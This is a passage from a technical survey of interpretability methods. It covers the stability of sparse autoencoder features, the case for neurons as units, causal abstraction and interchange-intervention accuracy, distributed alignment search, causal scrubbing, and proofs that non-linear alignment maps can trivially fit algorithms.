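Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two ways. The first, called stitching, was to move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE. Others improved its performance when added, which showed that its list was incomplete because it had missed the information they carried.

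No size of SAE gives a canonical list of features, because small SAEs miss some features and large ones include features that combine several others. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the directions found by another SAE, and showed that many features of larger SAEs were combinations of features from smaller ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, might break down into features for scientists, Germany and fame.

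Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether training produces a unique set of features by training 96 SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, the share that rarely reappeared fell only to about 8%.

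Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. But they were not simply noise, because the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the unstable features in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region of activation space but represent it with different axes.

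They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows the proposed cause can produce instability, although it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2. Subspaces may therefore be more reproducible units than single features, but these are hard to use as parts. The unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions by one measure of effective dimension, and a region that large is no easier to describe in words than the features inside it.

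Stability also depends partly on the method. An older type of SAE produced 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Whether to use it therefore depends on whether a researcher cares more about stability or accuracy.

A control with an untrained network gives better evidence that some features belong to GPT-2 itself. Interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) names this problem after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that "predicted" the people's emotions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic labelling still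 gave many features high scores, so the labels alone would not have been enough to tell the random network from a trained one.

### The return of the neuron

While some researchers debated SAEs, others went back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features, which removed one of the main reasons for training a separate SAE.

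In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread some of the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to discover. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and the data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, compared with 99–100% in the retrained one.

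Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. In modern MLPs a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

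Better models and tools explain part of this change, and a different idea of what counts as one job explains another part. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last of these would seem unrelated on their own, but someone who watched the neuron develop during training would see one job with an offshoot. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on such judgements and on how many weak activations are counted, and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

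Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about password cracking and on prompts about the Gospels. On both it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This agrees with Cammarata's broad conclusion, but it measures something different, and the "John" neuron might still count as polysemantic by Cammarata's standard because it is active on two unrelated topics.

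Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests at Goodfire, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model using these descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text, so a description as vague as "American states" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a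 replacement could repair.

### Replies to the case for neurons

Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Tigges and colleagues' experiments, published three weeks later, partly answer Potts's objection. They don't answer Hilton's, because a network of readable neurons can still be far too large to understand.

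inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on this problem by testing 23 open models. For each one, they measured how many neurons it must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. They also found that Goodfire's figure left out one MLP that is active on every token. Once they counted it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the reported 7.8%.

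Their other objection is that, in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed.

The choice of test inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to behaviour in those situations. If a neuron has a second function that it rarely performs, removing the activations responsible for that function will barely change the average, even if the function matters a great deal when it is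 used.

Even when neurons are readable, it can be unclear which ones explain a behaviour. Cammarata's essay describes how removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found that in smaller models, separate groups of neurons could often produce the same kind of change.

### Found, chosen or tested

Cammarata argues that networks have natural parts and that researchers should study them directly. The random-network control supports the first claim, since training evidently leaves structure that independent SAEs recover. The non-linear function also gives neurons boundaries that don't depend on the researcher's choice. But the evidence so far supports both stable SAE features and neurons, and it ought to favour one division over the others if only one were natural. Cammarata also counts poles, each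 of which is half a neuron, rather than whole neurons.

Leask and colleagues suggest a more pragmatic approach, choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar to make long transcripts easier to read. They averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before applying an SAE, because features for single tokens were too numerous and often concerned only syntax. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so someone who only wants a detector has little reason to insist on neurons. Franklin-Hall's argument also gives this pragmatic approach some support, because a mechanism has components only relative to some behaviour, and people choose the behaviour.

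How useful a decomposition is depends on what it's for. Dividing a nerve cell into four quarters is good enough for predicting that the cell will release neurotransmitter, but useless for working out why a drug that blocks sodium channels stops the release. Once someone has chosen a purpose, how well a decomposition serves it depends on the network, so the purpose alone doesn't settle which parts to choose.

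This is a reason to treat the decomposition as a hypothesis, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Meloux and colleagues similarly want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues came close to this when they listed in advance how neurons could have failed as units. Neurons might have had no identifiable roles of their own, responded strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or had activity that descriptions failed to predict. A stricter test would explain the same behaviour using equal numbers of neurons, SAE features and subspaces, and compare how well each explanation predicts the results of new interventions.

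Testing is the most defensible of these positions, because evidence can count against a decomposition even if no single decomposition is correct. But it doesn't fully avoid Franklin-Hall's problem, because every test needs a measure, and people choose that too. For example, Gemma 3 becomes simpler as it grows if we measure the share of neurons it needs, but about twenty times more complex if we measure the number. The number matters to anyone who wants to follow a single prediction from start to finish.

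## When a network implements a proposed algorithm

After choosing a network's parts, researchers can propose an algorithm and test whether those parts carry it out. Matching outputs aren't enough to show that they do, since the two rules for completing the sentence about Mary and John gave the same answers by different steps. Causal abstraction is the most fully developed test of the steps. A network passes if changes to its internal values have the same effects as the matching changes to the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first decide what the algorithm might be, then search the network for its variables.

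Much of this work uses a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. A person, animal or network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), because the items match in both pairs, and for (A, B, C, D), because they differ in both. The answer is no for (A, B, C, C). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while other primates and pigeons have not. Some researchers have argued that it requires symbolic reasoning of a kind that neural networks can't learn. The obvious symbolic algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results.

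### Causal models and interventions

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers first describe both as causal models. A causal model *M* = (**V**, *F*) consists of a set of variables **V** and a set of mechanisms *F*, one for each variable. Each mechanism is a rule that computes its variable's value from the values of other variables.

The equality algorithm needs seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1. Four are inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄. The other three use the XNOR function, which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

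- *B*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂), for whether the first pair matches
- *B*₂ = XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄), for whether the second pair matches
- *C* = XNOR(*B*₁, *B*₂), for whether the two relations are the same

Run(*M*) stands for the values of all the variables after the mechanisms have been applied from inputs to output. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 0, so *C* is 1, meaning "same".

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Fixing *B*₁ at 1 on this input changes *C* to 0, although the four inputs haven't changed. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its neurons, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and non-linear functions that set their values. Ablating a neuron to zero is therefore a hard intervention.

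### When two models agree

Let *L* be the network (the low-level model) and *H* the algorithm (the high-level model). *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here *L*ᵢ is the network after the intervention *i*. The function τ is the alignment map, which translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. The function ω translates interventions, so ω(*i*) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to *i*, and *H*_ω(*i*) is the algorithm after that change.

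The equation compares the results of two procedures. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. If both procedures always give the same values, the two models match both in what they do and in what they would do if someone changed something inside them.

This definition allows almost any τ. A constructive abstraction is a special case in which τ works variable by variable. Each variable *X* of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, Π_*X*, and a function π_*X* that turns the group's activations into a value of *X*. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that every such alignment can be broken down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging others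 into groups, and merging values that make no difference. They illustrate merging values with a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, calling crimson the cause would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

### The equality network in numbers

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that has the three-gate algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The network takes four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and uses the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

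1. The first hidden layer has four neurons. Two compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and the other two do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The sum of the first two is the size of the difference in the first pair, *p* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. The sum of the last two is *q* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|.
2. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*.
3. The output neuron multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up and applies ReLU. An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different".

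The alignment pairs *B*₁ with the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, *B*₂ with the last two, and *C* with the output. It pairs nothing with the second hidden layer. Each *B* is 1 if its two neurons are equal and 0 if they aren't.

The table shows an ordinary run on (1, 0, 1, 0) and two runs in which the first two hidden neurons take the values they would have on another input.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
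|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 (same) |
| First two neurons from an input starting 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 (different) |
| First two neurons from an input starting 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 (same) |

In the second row, the replacement comes from an input whose first two items match. The corresponding change to the algorithm sets *B*₁ to 1 and leaves *B*₂ at 0, so the algorithm also gives "different". In the third row, the replacement comes from another pair that doesn't match, so *B*₁ keeps its value and neither answer changes. The later layers depend only on *p* and *q*, each of which is 0 or 1 when the inputs are zeros and ones. The network's output is 0 when *p* = *q* and 0.01 otherwise, so its answer matches the algorithm's after every swap of this kind.

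The last step needs the minus signs, although the paper's matrix shows the weights as 0.99. With positive weights, the first run would give 1.98, or "different", which is wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract the corresponding terms in their formula for a larger version of the network. The subtraction helps when the inputs aren't just zeros and ones. If the items differ by 1 in one pair and by 3 in the other, the answer should be "same" because both pairs differ, but *p* − *q* isn't zero. Subtracting 0.99 times the sum brings the total down to −1.96, which ReLU turns into 0.

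The example also shows why τ has to be undefined for some states. Suppose we force the first two hidden neurons to (1, 1) and the last two to (0, 0). The neurons are equal within each pair, so the alignment would give *B*₁ = *B*₂ = 1 and the algorithm would output "same". But *p* is now 2 and *q* is 0, so the network outputs 0.02, which means "different". The state (1, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run, because at least one neuron in each pair is always zero. Constructive abstraction excludes such cases by allowing π to cover only some states. The claim that this network implements the algorithm is therefore about values that the network takes on real inputs.

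### Changing the axes first

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a two-neuron example of what can go wrong. Their network computes whether two inputs are both 1, and is right for all four possible input pairs. It rotates the input (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, then answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 is above zero.

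The obvious algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are true. Suppose *h*₁ stands for the first variable. On the input (0, 1), *h*₂ is 0.94. If we replace *h*₁ with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1), the algorithm predicts "true" because both variables are now true, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers "false".

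The network does implement the algorithm, but each variable is spread over both neurons. If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward, the network computes 0.08 and outputs "true".

Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a change of coordinates a translation, which they define as any one-to-one recoding of a model's variables, so the original values can always be recovered. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Researchers may therefore first describe the network in new coordinates and then group those coordinates into variables. This doesn't change the network's computation, because they convert back to the original neurons before the next layer runs.

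### Interchange interventions

Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to the network and the algorithm together. They run both on one input, the base, replace intermediate values with the matching values from a run on another input, the source, and compare the outputs. The algorithm's output predicts exactly what the network should answer if the alignment is correct.

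Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Only swaps between different inputs test whether the network carries out the algorithm's intermediate steps. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing inside the network, and IIA measures only how often the network's normal output matches the algorithm's.

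The number of possible swaps grows quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' larger hand-built network takes four objects, each one of three shapes, so it has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Replacing one intermediate variable requires a base input and a source input, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Replacing both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. They could check that the equation held for every combination, but researchers working on larger networks have to test a sample.

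A useless alignment can score well above zero. Suppose the items are random zeros and ones, and a researcher pairs *B*₁ with neurons that have no effect on anything. Swapping their values never changes the network's answer. In half of the cases, the first pair in the source shows the same relation as the first pair in the base, so the algorithm also predicts no change, and the alignment scores 50%. Scores for tasks with two equally common answers are therefore easier to judge against 50% than against zero.

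### Learning the rotation

Trying out groups of neurons one at a time takes too long in a large network, and it would miss the rotated variables of the two-neuron example altogether. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. Freeze the network, so that only the rotation can change.
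2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the layer's activations from both runs.
3. Replace the dimensions assigned to a variable in the base with those from the source, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. Repeat with other inputs.

The researcher has to set the number of dimensions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions each variable needs along with the rotation.

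Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on networks trained to do the equality task, with 16 or 32 neurons in each hidden layer. The networks were always right, even for objects absent from the training data. The researchers compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both relations and compares them. Another has a variable only for the relation in the first pair and computes the rest in the last step. The third stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. They also tested two alternatives to a learned rotation: a search through groups of neighbouring neurons, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. These are the best scores in the first hidden layer.

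| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Search through neuron groups | Closest neuron alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

No alignment of whole neurons came close to matching the three-gate algorithm, but a rotation matched it perfectly. If half of the swaps should have left the answer unchanged, and all of those did, then a score of 0.73 would mean that fewer than half of the swaps that should have reversed the answer did so.

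The near-perfect score in the second row is consistent with the first row, because the second algorithm describes the same process in less detail. A network that computes both relations also computes the first relation. The third algorithm describes a different process, and its score is no better than chance. All three algorithms always give the right answer, so the network's outputs alone couldn't have distinguished them.

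These figures come from the data used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. A flexible search can fit its training data without finding anything real, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed the task no better than chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small random networks. IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer offers many more directions to search. The trained networks had hidden layers about the same size as their input, so this control supports the result for them. It also shows that DAS could give misleadingly high IIA in large models, where researchers often search thousands of dimensions.

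### What a perfect score can miss

A second experiment showed a limit to what 100% IIA shows about a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, after it was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A short program can solve the task by checking whether the first sentence's word implies the second's, as "taxi" implies "car", and reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not".

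DAS found a perfect match at layer 9, with 256 dimensions for whether the first word implies the second and 256 for negation. The researchers then learned another rotation inside the first group to see whether it broke down further. The group split almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model had apparently stored the two words separately, and the pair behaved like a variable for their relation because the words determine that relation.

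When they ran the same test on the equality network, the score was 0.51. The dimensions for "the first pair matches" did not contain a separable record of which objects were in the pair. Both networks had perfect scores for their main algorithm, but only the equality network had kept the relation without the objects. Researchers who report that a network "represents" a relation need this test, or a similar one, to rule out a stored list of the related things.

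IIA also compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps. A proposed algorithm may contain a variable that nothing later depends on. If a researcher aligns it with a part of the network that also has no effect on the output, every swap leaves both outputs unchanged, and the variable passes the test even if the network doesn't compute it. The equation for exact transformation is stricter because it compares every variable of the algorithm. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a still stricter relation, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must match a particular piece of the network's computation. They leave open how often real examples meet this condition, and observe that researchers don't yet agree on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

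### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a proposed algorithm using only swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. In an IIA test, by contrast, most swaps are informative because they should change the answer in a particular way.

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping from each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. It allows two kinds of replacement. First, researchers can replace a component's activation with one from any input on which the corresponding variable has the same value. The last row of the table for the small equality network is an example, since neither (0, 1) nor (1, 0) is a matching pair. Second, researchers can replace anything irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on a random input. In the equality network, the first two hidden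 neurons shouldn't depend on the second pair of objects, so it shouldn't matter which objects are in that part of their input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It then compares the network's average performance with and without them, which should be about the same if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Part of the hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while another checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string.

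Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the proposed algorithm and, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, uses it only to choose replacement inputs. A vague hypothesis can therefore pass. Suppose someone proposes that every component carries the whole input and that all of it matters. No two different inputs then count as equivalent, so the hypothesis permits no replacements and performance can't fall. An interchange intervention can show that this hypothesis is false. If a component carried the whole input, swapping in its value from the source input would make the network answer as if it had received that input, which doesn't happen in most networks.

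In other cases causal scrubbing is the stricter test. When one component feeds two others, an interchange intervention gives both of them the same value. Causal scrubbing treats each path separately, so the two can receive activations from different inputs. This may produce combinations of activations that are never tested when measuring IIA, which can reveal that a hypothesis is false. However, the number of paths, and therefore the amount of computation, can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

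The two methods also combine errors differently. IIA scores each swap as right or wrong, while causal scrubbing compares averages, so an improvement on some inputs can cancel out damage on others. Each method therefore accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. Like IIA, causal scrubbing can't detect idle variables, because it measures only the network's final behaviour.

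### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, a principle they call "no computation without abstraction". They first offer this as a necessary condition, so a network that meets it might still not run the algorithm.

One reason is that a computation may have to be about something. The principle's name echoes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". On a common view, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. *B*₂ in the equality algorithm meets all three conditions. It tracks whether the second pair matches, the output depends on it, and if someone sets it to 0 when the pair does match, the answer is wrong. Geiger,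 Harding and Icard suggest that the matching parts of a network get this content from their causal role, but their principle is compatible with the view that representation requires more.

Their other reason is that the principle allows any translation, however contrived. Their example is a circuit with two inner gates. One, *D*₁, checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. The other, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and passes it to the output. The circuit has no gate for the second pair and never compares two relations, so it doesn't look like the three-gate algorithm. But if we define *B*₁ as *D*₁ and *B*₂ as XNOR(*D*₁, *D*₂), then *B*₂ always equals the relation in the second pair. In these variables, the circuit is exactly the three-gate algorithm.

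The difference shows up when someone intervenes. Setting *B*₁ to 1 in the original circuit requires fixing *D*₁ at 1 and also rewiring *D*₂ so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs. This is a much larger change than swapping a value, and it arguably builds the algorithm into the circuit. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that unrestricted translations let almost any network that solves a task fit any algorithm for it.

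Geiger, Harding and Icard later lean towards accepting the condition as sufficient too. Even a contrived translation identifies changes that would control the system in terms of the algorithm, which is what a causal explanation should do on their view of causation. They add that this may be enough only for someone who wants to explain one fixed behaviour. If we use the three-gate algorithm to explain how a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, we expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up and down as well. The circuit with *D*₁ and *D*₂ gives us no reason to expect this, because no part of it processes the second pair separately. The second position seems to require more than implementation, but it's closer to what most researchers want from an explanation, since they can test a network on only a small part of the inputs it will receive.

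### What a score below 100% supports

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. An IIA of 90% means that the network gave the output the algorithm predicted after 90% of the swaps tested. In the theory, the algorithm is then an approximate abstraction of the network to a degree of 0.9 on average. This doesn't imply that the network runs the algorithm 90% of the time, or that the algorithm describes 90% of the network.

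Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such figure depends on three choices: how to measure the similarity of two results, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the similarity scores into one number. IIA scores each comparison as right or wrong and takes the mean. Other researchers have used the largest error instead, so a single bad failure would determine the score. The mean is reasonable for describing typical behaviour. But a safety claim about a certain class of inputs may require the algorithm to be right on all of them, however high the average is on other inputs.

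The average also doesn't show where the failures are. A score of 90% could come from small irregularities spread over all inputs, or from one kind of input on which the network does something else. In the second case, a researcher could still say that the network implements the algorithm on the remaining inputs, if they can describe the exceptions in advance. The failed swaps are then a good place to start looking for a better algorithm.

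A low score doesn't rule out the algorithm, because the score also depends on the chosen alignment, which may be wrong. The search through neuron groups scored 0.60 on a network that a rotation matched perfectly. DAS can fail in the same way if the researcher picks the wrong layer or too few dimensions, or if the variable isn't stored in a linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues found such a case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no comparable example in a pretrained large language model.

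Even a high score applies only to the kinds of input tested. DAS could find a variable that exists only on those inputs, so the score on new inputs matters more than the score on the inputs used for the search. Some evidence suggests that alignments found with linear methods also hold on new inputs. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that knowing where a language model stores an algorithm's variables helped to predict whether it would get unfamiliar versions of a task right. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Models tended to answer correctly when they had mapped the new question onto the algorithm they already used.

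## Why a perfect match can be uninformative

An IIA of 100% can be weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm, because a flexible enough alignment map can produce a perfect score for almost any algorithm. Philosophers ran into an earlier form of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to compute.

### The rock and the reply

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that an object implements a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states, so that both go through the same sequence. Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to meet, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through states *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, while a simple machine passes through states A, B and A. If A stands for "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B stands for "*r*₂", the rock has gone through the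 machine's states in the right order. As long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state, a mapping can be built the same way for any other sequence.

David Chalmers replied that implementation also requires the right causal structure. The mapping describes only what the rock did, whereas a real machine would have behaved differently given a different input. Chalmers also required the object to have a separate part for each part of the computation's state, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes both requirements precise by requiring each variable of the algorithm to have its own part of the network, and interventions on the two to have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that a stronger triviality argument still applies when both requirements are met.

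### Any algorithm in any network

That argument comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, who let the alignment map be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations. They proved that for any algorithm, and any network that meets five assumptions, there is a map under which the two agree after every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

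1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
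5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, because some language models cannot produce certain words in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs a map that is in effect a lookup table. A single real number can distinguish countably many inputs, so the map can convert a layer's activations into new coordinates that each identify the entire input. The map assigns one coordinate to each variable of the algorithm and has at least one left over. In the equality task, the coordinate for *B*₁ determines whether the first pair matches because it determines what the first pair is. If nobody intervenes, converting the activations to the new coordinates and back changes nothing, so the network gives its usual right answer.

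Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 1, 0), and a researcher replaces the coordinate for *B*₁ with its value from a source input that starts 1, 1. That coordinate now identifies the source while the spare one still identifies the base, which never happens in an ordinary run. The map has to convert this combination back into activations, but ordinary runs don't restrict which ones. Since the two coordinates together determine that the algorithm would output "different", the map can convert them into activations that make the network output "different" too. Enough such activations exist for every combination to have its own, so the map stays one-to-one.

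In this case, the map supplies the algorithm's answer, and the network only outputs it. A different table would work equally well for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They compared alignments of whole neurons, linear maps of the kind DAS uses, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. Adding layers or neurons to a reversible network makes the map more complex.

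One experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on the equality task. Linear maps matched the three-gate algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished using the two relations by then. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Conclusions about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on the kind of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of more than 80% on networks with random weights, where a useless alignment would score about 50%.

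The results for indirect object identification were more extreme. The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to", or ABBA, and then outputs the appropriate name. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size.

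Training still made the algorithm easier to find, although the perfect scores alone couldn't show this. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training, but maps with one or two layers became sufficient only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

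The non-linear maps had limits too. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% on the trained equality network, even though the theorem should apply. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted those examples with more than 99% accuracy. The map was probably too small to store the table that the full set required.

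### Matching a model that can't do the task

Despite the perfect scores on untrained models, the algorithm is not an abstraction of an untrained Pythia model. Causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes, and an untrained model gives wrong answers. An alignment map can't correct them, because converting activations into new coordinates and back doesn't change the network's output. The theorem doesn't apply to these models either, since its fifth assumption is that the network solves the task.

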